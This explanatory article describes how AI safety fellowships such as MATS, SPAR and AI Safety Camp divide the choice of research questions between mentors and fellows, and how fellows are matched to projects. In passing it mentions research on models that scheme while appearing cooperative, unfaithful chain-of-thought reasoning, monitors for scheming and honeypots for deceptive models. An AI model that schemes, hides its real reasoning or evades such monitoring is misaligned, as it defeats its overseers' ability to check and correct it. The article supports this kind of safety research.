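# Who chooses the research question in AI safety fellowships: mentors or fellows

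## What does it mean for a research question to be assigned or proposed?

An AI safety fellowship is a fixed-term program in which a newcomer, the fellow, carries out a research project under an experienced researcher, the mentor. Some programs call the fellow a scholar or mentee. AI safety is the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by pursuing aims nobody meant to give them. Most fellowships last about three months, according to *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a 2026 guide for applicants. Some are part-time, unpaid and online, and others are full-time, paid and on site.

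MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is a full-time program that lasts ten to twelve weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London. Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months. The Summer 2026 cohort was the program's largest up to then, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Pivotal runs for nine weeks in a London office with about 25 fellows. Fellows usually produce a paper. For example, fellows in a program run by the AI company Anthropic studied how one model can pick up a preference for owls from number sequences generated by another model that has that preference.

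A "newcomer" is new to AI safety but not always to research. MATS draws undergraduates, PhD students, engineers and policy professionals, and accepts about 4 to 7 percent of applicants. Of the 63 fellows in its winter 2023–24 cohort, 28 percent had a PhD or were working on one, while 38 percent had at most a bachelor's degree or were still in college. *Roadmap* describes two typical entrants, a scientist from another field who has done research for years but codes little, and a software engineer with no research experience. The scientist has probably chosen research questions before, though in a field with different habits, while the engineer may never have had to.

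Mentors may spend only a few hours a week with each fellow. MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour of meetings a week to discuss recent results and direction, with Slack messages in between. One biosecurity mentor in the autumn 2026 cohort offered two half-hour meetings a week and quick answers to conceptual questions, but warned, "I will not debug code." When MATS surveyed its winter 2023–24 fellows, they reported a median of 2.0 hours a week of communication with their mentor and a mean of 3.0. Research managers, who are program staff, provide some additional support through a weekly check-in about progress, bottlenecks and computing needs.

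MATS fellows normally commit to 40 hours a week, and the typical fellow works about 38 of them without their mentor. Even a mentor who firmly sets the question therefore leaves many decisions about the research to the fellow.

### The four decisions

"Choosing the question" covers four separate decisions: the area, the question, the method and the next experiment. An invented project helps to distinguish them. Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. Safety researchers would like to read it to catch a model that is about to do something harmful, but this works only if the text reflects what drives the answer.

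The area here is monitoring AI systems by reading their written reasoning. An area is usually part of a research agenda, a connected set of questions that a researcher or group is pursuing. A mentor with an agenda on monitoring might also ask whether training can make the written reasoning less informative, or whether a second model could do the reading.

Researchers call a model's stated reasoning faithful if it reflects what drives the model's answer. Whether models reason faithfully is far too big a question for twelve weeks, so someone has to scope it, which means narrowing it to a question that a fellow can answer with the time, skills and computing power available. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) shows how narrow the question can become. It covers only the cases in which a model followed a misleading hint, 10,506 of roughly 35,000 responses, and checks whether the model's reasoning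 and its visible answer each acknowledge the hint. A mentor who hands over either version could fairly say they assigned the question, but the broad one gives the fellow much more freedom and much more work.

The method must also be chosen. To test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful, a researcher can give it a problem, add a remark that points to a wrong answer, and see whether the answer changes and whether the reasoning mentions the remark. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) recounts earlier work of this kind, which found that reasoning models rarely mention the hints that influence them. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes another method, in which researchers make a model unlearn chosen steps of its reasoning and check whether its predictions change. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translated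 what happens in the model's successive layers, at each word of the reasoning, into readable terms and trained a classifier on the result to detect unfaithful reasoning. A fellow good at mathematics and a fellow good at running large batches of prompts might reasonably choose different methods.

The smallest decision is which experiment to run next, and it comes up every few days. Suppose that in the first batch of results, hints attributed to a professor change many answers, while hints in a file's metadata change almost none. The fellow can strengthen the metadata hints, drop them, or pause to find out why the two kinds differ. She will probably have done one of these before the weekly meeting.

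A mentor can assign the area and the question and still let the fellow choose the method and the next experiment. In one cybersecurity stream at MATS (one or more mentors with a shared agenda, plus the fellows they take on), for example, the mentors assign the direction and promise "significant tactical freedom."

Lotte Bailyn drew this distinction in 1985, writing about industrial research laboratories. She called the freedom to set one's own research agenda "strategic autonomy" and the freedom to decide how to work on a set problem "operational autonomy." Based on preliminary data, she argued that technical careers should start with more operational autonomy and that strategic autonomy should increase later. She thought most labs did the reverse, claiming to offer strategic autonomy while controlling researchers' daily work.

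For *Creativity in the R&D Laboratory* (1987), Amabile and Gryskiewicz asked 120 industrial scientists to describe one episode of high creativity and one of low creativity. Freedom was the feature of the work environment that came up most in the high-creativity stories. Over 74 percent of the scientists mentioned freedom or control at least once, and they talked more often about freedom in how to work than in what to work on. Over 48 percent mentioned constraint as an obstacle. Amabile and Gryskiewicz concluded that managers should set a project's overall goals firmly and give the team as much freedom as possible in how to reach them.

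This evidence applies only loosely to fellowships. It consists of recollections by employees of companies that had products to make, and it concerns creativity, whereas a fellowship also exists to train people. Still, it's a reason to doubt that a fellow with an assigned question has lost the freedom that matters most to the quality of the work.

### Five arrangements

Who makes which decision varies between mentors, and the possibilities form a rough scale, from the least freedom for the fellow to the most.

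| Arrangement | Area | Question | Method | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned question | Mentor | Mentor | Fellow, within the mentor's wording | Fellow |
| Project menu | Mentor | Mentor writes several, fellow picks one | Mostly fellow | Fellow |
| Joint shaping | Mentor | Both | Both | Fellow |
| Proposal within the mentor's agenda | Mentor | Fellow, with the mentor's consent | Fellow | Fellow |
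| Free proposal | Fellow | Fellow | Fellow | Fellow |

With an assigned question, the mentor settles the question before the fellow starts work. In the invented project, the mentor gives the fellow this question: when a misleading hint changes a model's answer, how often does the stated reasoning mention the hint? The mentor has chosen the area, the question and, through its wording, half of the method. The fellow still picks the models and the kinds of hint, decides what counts as a mention, and chooses what to run after the first results. A stricter mentor could also provide the hints and the scoring rule, which would make the fellow's role close to that of a research assistant.

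A project menu is a short list of projects that the mentor has scoped and the fellow chooses from. The list might include the hint study, a project on unlearning reasoning steps, and another on whether a second model can spot unfaithful reasoning. The fellow may show some judgment in guessing which project will work, but she doesn't have to come up with one herself. Once she has chosen, her position is much the same as with an assigned question. SPAR, a part-time remote program, works like a very large menu. Applicants for its spring 2026 round could look through more than 130 projects.

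In joint shaping, the mentor and fellow develop the question together, and neither could easily say afterwards whose it was. The mentor brings the research area and a worry that companies may come to depend on reading their models' reasoning before anybody knows how far to trust it. The fellow, who used to build customer-service software, wonders whether models are less open about their reasons when they say what a user wants to hear. After a few conversations and a quick test, they agree to compare hints that express the user's opinion with hints that only point to a wrong answer. They also choose the method together, and the fellow then runs the experiments.

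This middle arrangement is the usual one at MATS. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, mentors most often "shaped" their fellows' research, while some assigned topics or presented a list. MATS (2026) likewise tells applicants that fellows typically scope their projects with their mentor in the early weeks. "Shaping" can mean anything from tightening one phrase in a fellow's plan to talking the fellow out of the plan.

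A fellow who proposes a question within the mentor's agenda writes it herself, but it has to fit the agenda. For example, she might read the mentor's earlier papers on monitoring, notice that they all use short problems, and propose to test whether faithfulness falls as the reasoning gets longer. The mentor can refuse or ask for a narrower version, but the fellow is responsible for defending the idea and designing the tests. The biosecurity mentor who will not debug code gives fellows "wide latitude" of this sort, provided the mentor agrees that the project is useful and viable.

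With a free proposal, the fellow chooses the area too. She might bring the faithfulness question because it has bothered her for a year, or a question from another part of the field, and the program then looks for someone willing to supervise it. The program or the mentor may still have to approve the plan, but they don't supply it. The drawback is that the mentor may have no code or partial results to share and no particular stake in the answer. A mentor can be distant from the project even when they work in the same area. One fellow in the winter 2023–24 cohort, whose mentor knew the project only at a high level, called this great for intellectual freedom and exploration, but added that more involvement could have been useful. This freedom probably fits better with longer support, such as the MATS Residency, which offers researchers 6 to 24 months to pursue an ambitious agenda.

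The scale is less clear in practice. Applicants to MATS decide which streams to apply to, so even a fellow with an assigned question has usually had a say in the area. MATS also tells fellows in general, including those whose mentors assign the direction, to expect an "independent research project." The word "independent" here describes how the fellow works and doesn't indicate who chose the question. *Who Decides a Scientist's Research Agenda*, a 2025 article about German professors, treats even their freedom to choose topics as a matter of degree.

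### Research taste

Much of the disagreement over these arrangements is about research taste, which MATS defines as "good judgment about research direction and strategy." MATS looks for taste in its fellows alongside depth (mastery of a specialty) and breadth (familiarity with the field as a whole). Its description of taste includes choosing questions and sub-questions, but also choosing hypotheses and assumptions to test, deciding how to measure progress and present findings, handling risks such as making AI more capable, and deciding when to abandon or redirect a line of work.

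Neel Nanda, who by MATS's count has worked with about 60 of its fellows, studies interpretability, the attempt to understand what goes on inside AI models. He defines taste even more broadly, applying it to any ambiguous decision in research that has no obvious way to find the right answer. Examples include deciding whether a strange result is a clue or noise, whether an experiment will settle anything, and which findings are worth telling people about. His definition covers both gut feeling and the explicit knowledge of a field that lets a researcher explain that feeling or overrule it.

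Picking the problem is a small part of both definitions. The fellow with the assigned hint study needs taste to decide whether the failure of the metadata hints is interesting, and later to choose which four of her forty charts to include. MATS asks applicants to its empirical track for "enough research taste to know which experiments are worth running," a skill they need whoever chose the question. It also tests those applicants on taste, so it evidently expects fellows to arrive with some. A fellow with an assigned question therefore still gets plenty of practice at judgment, but not at the first and largest choice, which she will face when she leaves the program and applies for a grant.

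People who want mentors to choose the question hope fellows will start quickly on a project that someone competent has already scoped. MATS scopes projects in its empirical track to produce something concrete by the end, such as a paper or software, and a fellow who spends four of twelve weeks looking for a question has eight left to answer it. Those who want fellows to choose hope they will later be able to judge what is worth working on and continue without a mentor. Fellows may need that ability soon, because the MATS extension phase typically begins about two weeks after the main program ends, and MATS expects fellows by then to pursue their research "with high autonomy."

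## Who picks the question in current programs?

AI safety programs usually tell applicants, in a sentence or two, who will choose their project. MATS says in its general description that fellows and mentors work out a direction together. That is fair as an average, but the mentors of each stream write their own rules, which differ a lot. Asymmetric Security, a cybersecurity company that runs one stream, assigns its fellows a direction. Halcyon, a funder that runs another, promises "full freedom" to fellows who want to build a product or an organization.

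### The count at MATS

MATS publishes a short entry for each stream and groups the entries into seven tracks, or broad research areas. In the 2026 entries, the mentors of 47 streams say how they settle on a project. The table sorts those streams by arrangement and counts each stream once, even if it appears in several tracks or cohorts.

| Arrangement | Streams | Wording from one of them |
|---|---|---|
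| Assigned question | 6 | "We will assign the project direction" |
| Project menu | 12 | "We'll provide fellows with a short list of projects" |
| Joint shaping | 18 | "We will construct a project together" |
| Proposal within the mentor's agenda | 4 | "wide latitude to decide on a specific project," subject to the mentor's agreement |
| Free proposal | 0 | |
| More than one of these | 7 | "talk through project ideas with scholar, or scholar will pick from a list" |

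These numbers cover only the streams whose mentors state a rule, and many state none. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* names 56 streams for winter 2027 alone. The mentors in MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* tell applicants only that most fellows will work on something that fits a mentor's ongoing research. Neel Nanda's summer 2026 entry on MATS's program page describes his approach to interpretability but not how his fellows get their projects. His fellows may settle their research question before the main program starts. In winter 2023–24, he chose fellows mainly on their work in pairs during a research sprint, and MATS reported that the accepted pairs continued their sprint projects.

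A few placements are debatable. In MATS's *Founding and Field-Building*, a mentor who works on forecasting and coordination cares mainly that the fellow is excited about the direction and that they are a good match. The table puts that stream among the four proposals, though the mentor doesn't quite promise that the fellow will choose. The table omits a stream on biosecurity countermeasures. In their MATS entry, its mentors fix the areas and allow "some latitude" within them, but don't make clear who picks the project.

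Mentors assign the question or offer a menu in 18 streams, and mentors and fellows shape it jointly in another 18. Fellows write the question themselves in only four. Counting streams probably understates how many fellows work on a mentor's project, because streams vary widely in size. The Anthropic stream, which offers a menu, is a coalition of many mentors. Before the summer 2026 cohort, MATS expected dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organizations to pitch projects there. Byron Cohen, the biosecurity mentor who gives "wide latitude," writes about working with a single fellow.

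Joint shaping was also the most common arrangement when MATS surveyed its winter 2023–24 cohort about mentors' influence on project choice. The survey describes what happened, while the stream entries describe what mentors intend, so their agreement is mildly reassuring. It shouldn't count for much more than that, because 52 percent of that cohort's final presentations involved interpretability, which made the program narrower than the one MATS runs now.

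Fellows can suffer when they misread what a mentor expects. One fellow in that cohort had two mentors and realized too late that one wanted to code without discussing the high-level questions, while the other left the direction so open that the fellow mostly had to work it out alone.

### What mentors fix when they assign a project

Mentors who assign projects usually set a direction and leave the fellow to find the exact question. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, runs two of the six streams that assign projects. One studies scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. Its mentors set "the high-level project direction" but warn applicants that they can't yet tell exactly what the project will look like when fellows start.

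Apollo's other stream gives fellows less choice at the start, because they all work on the same project, developing monitors that look for scheming in an AI agent's behavior without examining the inside of the model. In the MATS entry, the mentor recommends that fellows spend all their working time on this project, with no side projects. But the mentor also promises a lot of freedom in day-to-day decisions and in setting direction, and hopes that after a few weeks the fellow will understand the project better than the mentor does. If that happens, the fellow could have a large say in choosing the next question, despite having had none in the first.

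Evan Fields, a research scientist at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, has two broad projects in mind for MATS fellows and will choose between them himself. Both concern metagenomic detection, which means sequencing all the genetic material in a sample to look for dangerous pathogens. One would find out when AI tools are useful enough in this work to justify their computing cost. The other would test whether a language model trained on genomes can flag surprising sequences. Fields tells applicants in MATS's *Evan Fields* that his choice will depend on his team's needs and on which fellows match with him, and that a parallel fellowship will probably have started on one of the projects by then.

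Once Fields has chosen, the fellow has "both autonomy and responsibility to pick concrete work directions." Whether a genome model can spot novel pathogens is about as broad a question as whether language models reason faithfully, and Fields expects the fellow to do much of the scoping. He also has no cleanly labeled set of sequences that the model should flag, so the fellow will have to work out what success would look like. Although the question is assigned, working on it takes a good deal of the judgment that people associate with proposing one.

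Asymmetric Security's stream is similar. According to the company's MATS entry, the stream builds realistic benchmarks for defensive cybersecurity, which test how well AI systems can protect a network, using data from the company's work on real incidents. The fellow knows in advance what the product will be but presumably still decides much of what to test.

In the remaining two streams, fellows may receive something closer to a finished question. Mentors at Google DeepMind "propose and distribute" projects on deceptive models, including honeypots, which are tests that give a model a seemingly safe chance to misbehave. Redwood Research works on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they try to cause harm. It assigns projects by default but is open to pitches from fellows, who would have to persuade someone who already has a project for them.

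### Choosing from a list

Mentors differ in how firmly they hold fellows to a list of projects. Another Google DeepMind mentor, who works on monitoring AI systems and testing safety methods, is the strictest. Fellows join teams of two or three, pick a project from a predefined list and work in fast sprints with regular deadlines. In the MATS entry, the mentor tells applicants not to expect to work on their own research idea. Fellows will probably be able to refine the listed projects, and they decide the low-level details fairly independently.

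A third mentor at the same company proposes about five projects, chosen because they matter for safety and are tractable, "to set scholars up for success." The fellow then owns the project and should treat the mentor's suggestions as advice, "not orders!" The mentor will also consider a project proposed by the fellow if it is well articulated, promising and in line with the mentor's interests.

Mentors in five of the twelve menu streams are open to fellows' ideas in this way. The five are that stream, the Anthropic stream, a summer 2026 stream on AI control, and two biosecurity streams. In one of the biosecurity streams, MATS fellows build mathematical models to compare the value of measures against pandemics. The mentor provides a short list but is also happy to discuss a fellow's proposals and where the mentor could help. The other stream tests AI models for dangerous scientific capabilities.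 In an entry for MATS, its mentor offers to pitch a few ideas, help the fellow decide, and help scope any project the fellow suggests instead.

Elsewhere, fellows can change the projects on a mentor's list. Gabriel Kulp studies side channels, which are unintended leaks of information through, for example, a chip's radio emissions or power use. MATS's *Gabriel Kulp* introduces him as the head of a nonprofit that works on securing AI data centers. In MATS's *Systems Security*, he explains that mentors pitch example projects, fellows modify them and pitch them back, and the team decides which to pursue. Work begins once everyone has agreed on a written problem, hypothesis and testing plan. Kulp also encourages fellows to fail fast and switch to a fallback project.

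In MATS's *Policy and Governance*, the mentors of a stream on cooperation between China and the West give fellows a shortlist in week one and ask them to scope the projects before settling on one. The fellows therefore know something about how hard each project would be when they choose, which they would have to guess if they picked from one-line descriptions.

Aman Patel and Adin Richards, who work on physical defenses against engineered pathogens, such as protective equipment and shelters, offer the clearest example of fellows choosing from a mentor's list. In MATS's *Aman Patel, Adin Richards*, they promise a short list of projects and a conversation about which one most excites or best suits the fellow. They don't invite proposals from outside the list. They want fellows who come up with many approaches to a problem and are happy to change course when the findings call for it, so they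 evidently expect fellows to supply ideas once a project has begun.

### Talking it through

Half of the 18 streams where mentors and fellows shape projects together describe the process in almost the same words: the mentor will "talk through project ideas" with the fellow. The phrase also appears in three of the seven streams with more than one rule. Mentors probably chose it from options on a form. An applicant can tell from it that there will be a conversation, but not who is likely to bring the idea.

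MATS mentors differ in how much they want to direct a project. Patrick Butlin, who studies whether AI systems could matter morally, wants applicants who already have ideas about the topic and are keen to explore them. Paul Riechers and Adam Shai, who study how neural networks represent the world, welcome fellows who will take the lead on a relevant project of their choice. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher, enjoys being "pretty involved in projects" and finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone to execute fast from scratch. All of them will "talk through project ideas," but a fellow could easily end up pursuing their own question with Butlin and mostly the mentor's question with Conmy.

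Stephen Casper, who works on AI governance and technical safeguards, looks for fellows who have shown initiative in coming up with and leading earlier projects, according to MATS's *Stephen Casper (Cas)*. That suggests he wants fellows to contribute to the research question, though he doesn't promise them a say in it.

Other mentors describe how they discuss projects with fellows, and some start by asking for the fellow's ideas or interests. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which develops ways to screen orders for synthetic DNA, asks interested fellows to think of projects that use their strengths. The mentor then helps each fellow find a specific project that fits the company's direction and refine its scope. At FLF, a small organization that works on improving collective human reasoning and foresight, the mentor asks for the fellow's interests "right away," along with a proposal or two if the fellow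 has them. According to the mentor's entry for MATS, the mentor and fellow spend the first week or two revising these ideas, discussing alternatives and perhaps running small experiments. The mentor doesn't mind if the fellow changes direction later.

Other mentors start from their own ideas. In MATS's *Strategy and Forecasting*, a mentor who studies dangerous technologies that AI might make possible has a few directions to pitch. Mentor and fellow pick a broad area from these and narrow it together, "with me leaning on my sense of what's tractable and high-value." This joint shaping is close to offering a menu, because although the fellow takes part in every step, the mentor supplies the options and most of the judgment about which version will work.

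Lee Sharkey, who develops methods for taking neural networks apart to see how they work, goes further than most mentors in refusing to choose the question for the fellow. He and the fellow must reach a consensus, and he won't tell anyone to work on a particular direction because, in his experience, good research needs intrinsic motivation. But he would like every project to build on SPD, one such method, or at least draw on it. His fellows therefore have a real say over the question, but within an area much smaller than interpretability as a whole.

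Organizations that host fellows have their own priorities. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit, is looking for a mathematical way to explain what neural networks do. Mentor and fellow choose a project together, based on ARC's research goals and the fellow's preferences. Most ARC fellows work on several projects, and some have several mentors, so the first choice matters less than it would in a stream with one project per fellow. Eleos, a nonprofit concerned with the interests of AI systems, also takes project ideas from both mentor and fellow. Its mentor explains in MATS's *Founding and Field-Building* that the project must fit Eleos's priorities as well as the fellow's goals and skills.

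Fellows in the founding track may build an organization or run an event instead of writing a paper, so "research question" has a broader meaning there. At BlueDot Impact, which trains people for careers in AI safety, the mentor and fellow design the project together over the first one or two weeks. The mentor gives the fellow a lot of freedom to shape it, along with regular feedback and introductions to people who can help.

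### When the fellow brings the question

Two of the four streams that rely on proposals show how much control a mentor can keep. One is about gradual disempowerment, the worry that people will slowly lose economic and political influence as AI systems take over their work. MATS's *Policy and Governance* lists three example projects from the stream's mentors, who ask applicants either to narrow one into a more specific question that reflects their own interests or to propose something else. The mentors want fellows to arrive with "inner conviction" about a starting point, and they expect the best work to come from self-directed fellows "pursuing their own research taste." But fellows need the mentors' approval, and the mentors may ask for a change of scope if a project falls outside the target area.

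The proposal is part of the application, so it is partly a test of whether an applicant can turn a broad theme into a question. Applicants who can't probably won't get in. More generally, MATS warns applicants that some streams may ask for a longer research proposal.

The second stream covers institutions for a world with very advanced AI and ways to make society more resilient to AI. Its fellows may propose one or several projects within those directions. Mentor and fellow then work on them together, examine how the project is supposed to do good, and narrow it to something tractable within two weeks. This is close to joint shaping. The main differences are who proposes an idea first and that the mentor makes the fellow responsible for driving the project.

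Seven streams combine more than one way of choosing a project. A mentor who supervises papers on dangerous AI capabilities may assign a project, offer a list or talk through ideas with the fellow. Another mentor wants to design a government insurance scheme for AI disasters. He or she sets the core challenge for technical fellows and works out the details with them, but pitches several projects to non-technical fellows. Investors who help fellows build companies in AI assurance (ways of checking that AI systems can be trusted) let fellows propose a project or develop one from a shortlist of open problems.

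Active Site, which measures how much AI helps people do biology, lets fellows take a project it has already identified or develop their own within its research area. By the start of the program, it expects to have data from a new study of novices using AI, including chat logs and weekly lab notebook entries. Fellows can use the data for either kind of project, so a fellow could bring her own question without having to collect all the data herself, as independent projects often require.

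Fellows in the Halcyon stream could have the most or the least freedom in the whole program, depending on whether they are founders or generalists. Founders may build what they like within AI safety, biosecurity and critical cybersecurity. They should arrive with rough ideas and opinions about direction but not a refined pitch. Generalists get a priority project to go through thousands of people in Halcyon's database and match them with organizations that might hire them.

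No stream lets every fellow choose any area, and even Halcyon's founders have to stay within three fields. This is because MATS selects mentors first and then fellows to suit them, which gives it a large say over the areas well before any mentor and fellow discuss a question. For winter 2023–24, MATS judged prospective mentors partly on how much their agenda might reduce the risk of catastrophe, what trusted experts thought of it, and whether it might open up a new approach. MATS decided afterwards that the program leaned too heavily toward interpretability, so it planned to shift the mix of research and to support mentors in AI governance.

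Mentors also have their own work to think about. In the same cohort, 74 percent of the mentors who answered said that mentoring took time from projects they were pursuing anyway, and "advancing my particular projects" was among the benefits they mentioned most. Fellows make up for some of that time when they work on the mentor's agenda, but mostly not when they pursue an unrelated question, even a good one.

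In an older, undated *Frequently Asked Questions*, MATS let applicants apply with their own research proposal but warned that this route was likely to be more selective than applying under a mentor. Applicants now apply to streams. Researchers who want to set their own agenda now have the MATS Residency, but it is for people with a substantial body of work and takes up to 30 a year. MATS also reserves one of its tracks, Incubation, for people founding a new agenda or organization, and says it isn't for those who want to join or extend an existing agenda.

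### Other programs

Most of the other programs have a simpler rule than MATS. In the Anthropic Fellows Program, which Anthropic runs separately from its MATS stream, mentors pitch projects, and fellows choose one and help shape it. This falls between choosing from a menu and shaping the question jointly.

SPAR applicants choose from a list of projects when they apply, so they commit to a project before they have worked with the mentor. Most MATS applicants commit to a mentor's agenda and settle on the project later. They know less than SPAR applicants about the work they are signing up for, but they have more chance to influence it. They also run a greater risk of ending up with a project they wouldn't have applied for.

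Pivotal also runs a biodefense fellowship, which encourages applicants to look through a list of its mentors' projects to learn about the research directions. This suggests that fellows choose from mentors' projects, though the listed projects may be examples rather than the only options.

AI Safety Camp shows most clearly why a single label for a whole program can mislead. Project leads propose research questions and recruit small teams to work on them, so only the leads bring their own ideas. Everyone else chooses among questions that other people have proposed, much as SPAR applicants do. If each lead recruited four teammates, four in five participants would be working on someone else's question.

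| Program and role | Who proposes the question | What the participant chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows Program, fellow | Mentor | Which project to take, and partly how to shape it |
| SPAR, mentee | Mentor | Which posted projects to apply to |
| AI Safety Camp, project lead | The participant | The question and the team |
| AI Safety Camp, team member | Project lead | Which team to apply to |

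Fellows in the same MATS stream can also differ in how much say they have over the research question. Kulp's team decides together which projects to pursue. If the team picks one fellow's modified pitch, that fellow has helped write the question and the others have joined it. A teammate who preferred another project is then in nearly the same position as a fellow whose mentor assigned one, even though the stream's rule is the same for everyone.

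## How do project pitches, trial periods and matching work?

MATS matches many of its fellows twice. At admission, it places each fellow in a stream, which determines the research area and sometimes the mentor. After the fellow arrives, she and the stream's mentors decide on the project, and in a large stream she may also learn only then who will supervise her. A fellow can therefore get into her preferred stream but not get the mentor she wanted. For example, she might choose a stream because of one mentor's work on deception, then find that five others chose it for the same reason and the mentor has room for two.

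### Matching to a stream at admission

Applicants to MATS rank the streams they would like to join. Mentors read the applications to their own streams, often interview applicants or set them a work test, and rank the ones they want. MATS then uses both sets of rankings, neither of which covers projects, to decide who gets an offer.

The results for summer 2026 look fairly good for the people who got in. According to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, 108 applicants accepted an offer, and 40 (37 percent) joined the stream they had ranked first. Another 26 joined their second or third choice, and 24 joined a stream they had ranked fourth or lower. The remaining 18 joined a stream they hadn't ranked, often because they hadn't submitted a ranking. MATS lets people apply to as many streams as they like, so a fellow may still be happy with their fifth choice. But the figures leave out people who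 turned down an offer and the great majority of the roughly 2,200 applicants, who never got one.

Mentors' capacity matters at least as much as applicants' preferences. In winter 2023–24, MATS couldn't afford all the fellows its mentors wanted, so its executives allocated places according to how valuable one more fellow would be to each mentor. An experienced mentor might get four places before a newer one got any, but a new mentor's first fellow might come before an experienced mentor's eighth. MATS reported that acceptance rates that winter ranged from 2.6 percent for one mentor to 33 percent for another, so an applicant's chances depended heavily on which mentor's agenda she preferred.

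### The Anthropic stream's pitch session

The Anthropic stream leaves an unusual amount to the second matching. Applicants submit one application for all its mentors. The stream's entry, MATS's *Anthropic*, lists eleven researchers, whose interests range from the inner workings of models to cybersecurity and the welfare of AI systems. In summer 2026, applicants could name mentors they were particularly interested in but didn't have to commit to one.

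The program starts with a session where researchers pitch projects they would like to supervise. Fellows may pitch projects too. Fellows then get about a week to "derisk and trial" the projects before they submit their preferences. From the second week, the stream assigns fellows to projects, and whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor. Other supervisors who like the project can join as co-mentors, and some end up as involved as the primary mentor. But the primary mentor makes the main decisions at the project's milestones and is the default person to ask for advice. A fellow who ranks a project first is therefore also choosing a supervisor, and may reasonably prefer a less interesting project with someone they work well with.

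Derisking a project means testing early whatever seems most likely to make it fail. In the invented study of misleading hints, the obvious risk is that current models mostly ignore the hints, which would leave almost no cases to study. A fellow can check this in an afternoon by running a model on 300 problems with and without hints. If only three answers change, she can rank the project low or ask the mentor whether harder problems would help. If 90 change, she has some working code and a good reason to rank the project first.

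A fellow can spend the rest of the trial week on a second project and on conversations with the people who pitched. A week is probably enough to find out that a dataset is unusable or that a mentor answers messages slowly. She will learn little about whether the results will be interesting in the second month, which is harder to judge, even for the mentor. The trial also uses up one of the twelve weeks of MATS in winter 2027.

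The rule about primary mentors doesn't work when a fellow pitches the project, since she can't supervise herself. MATS doesn't explain what happens then. Presumably a mentor has to like the idea enough to take it on, so pitching is a way for the fellow to look for a sponsor. This is still useful because she can make her case to many researchers at once, whereas in a stream with a single mentor she could make it to only one.

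Anthropic's separate Fellows Program works similarly. In its posting for cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic tells applicants to expect a "project selection & mentor matching process" and names several potential mentors, but doesn't ask applicants to pick one. For the cohort that started in October 2025, Anthropic planned to begin this process in the first week, with several project discussion sessions and follow-up conversations.

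### Who gets the popular project

Ranked preferences alone don't always settle who should get which project. Suppose three fellows, A, B and C, have heard pitches for three projects, each with room for one fellow. A and C both prefer project 1, then 2, then 3, while B prefers project 1, then 3, then 2. One simple way to score an assignment is to add up the ranks, with one point for a first choice and three for a last choice, so lower totals are better. There are six possible assignments.

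| A gets | B gets | C gets | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 | 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 |
| Project 1 | Project 3 | Project 2 | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 |
| Project 2 | Project 1 | Project 3 | 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 |
| Project 2 | Project 3 | Project 1 | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 |
| Project 3 | Project 1 | Project 2 | 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 |
| Project 3 | Project 2 | Project 1 | 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 |

A total of 3 would mean that everyone got her first choice, which is impossible because all three want project 1. The best possible total is 5, and two assignments reach it. In both, B gets project 3, and A and C get projects 1 and 2 in either order. A and C submitted identical lists, so the mentors have to break the tie. If the mentor of project 1 prefers C, perhaps because C got the experiment running during the trial week, C gets project 1 and A gets project 2.

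B has some reason to feel unfairly treated. As far as the lists show, she wanted project 1 as much as the others did, but she loses it before any mentor has expressed a view because her second choice is the project nobody else wants. If she had copied the others and ranked the projects 1, 2, 3, all six possible assignments would have tied at 6, and drawing lots to break the tie would have given her a one-in-three chance of each project. On average, she would have done no better than by ranking honestly, since she would have been equally likely to get her true first, second and last choices. But the gamble would have been sensible if she cared about project 1 and hardly at all about the difference between the other two. Any program that simply minimizes the sum of ranks gives some fellows a reason to misstate their preferences.

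Mentors could also have more than a tie-breaking vote. Suppose the mentor of project 1 wants B. Under either of the assignments that score 5, B and that mentor would rather work with each other than with the partners they got. The program could match them, but the total would rise to 6, and either A or C would end up with project 3, her last choice. Whether that is worth it depends on how much better the project would go with B, which the fellows' rankings don't measure. MATS doesn't publish a formula for the Anthropic stream. It tells applicants that their interests and what they hope to get out of the program will both count, which suggests that someone uses judgment to make the matches.

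The easiest way to deal with an oversubscribed project is to let more fellows join it. If project 1 can take two fellows, two of the three get their first choice and the third gets her second, so the best total falls to 4. If it can take all three, everyone gets her first choice. The Anthropic stream seems to allow some sharing of this kind, since MATS mentions daily meetings among fellows on the same project. But the mentors of projects 2 and 3 might then have nobody to work with, and one mentor would have to supervise a team. Mentors who worry about this could stop pitching.

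Now suppose B also pitches her own idea, project 4, and ranks it first, followed by 1, 3 and 2. If no mentor sponsors project 4, her list goes back to 1, 3, 2 and she ends up on project 3. The pitch hasn't hurt her match, although she may have spent part of the trial week on it. She would be worse off if she had listed only project 4, because she would have had no say in which of the other projects she got.

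If the mentor of project 2 does sponsor B's idea, project 4, but has time for only one project, project 2 is dropped. B gets her own project. A and C still compete for project 1, but the loser now gets project 3, which both ranked last. When mentoring time is fixed, one fellow's successful pitch can leave another fellow with a worse project.

Some universities use software to match students to projects. The University of Sheffield asked students to rank five projects from a multidisciplinary set and fed the rankings into an optimization program. The program also had to mix students from different departments in each group, so the university couldn't promise anyone a first choice. A fellowship stream has the same problem when a project needs, for example, one strong engineer and one person who knows the theory. With a dozen fellows, though, the mentors can probably work out the assignments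 by talking.

### Revising a list instead of pitching

The Google DeepMind mentors who work on monitoring and safety testing will "most likely" hold a joint project selection phase with the company's other MATS mentors, in which the mentors present a list of projects and fellows can iterate on them. Each project will then have at least one main mentor, and the mentors may supervise some projects together.

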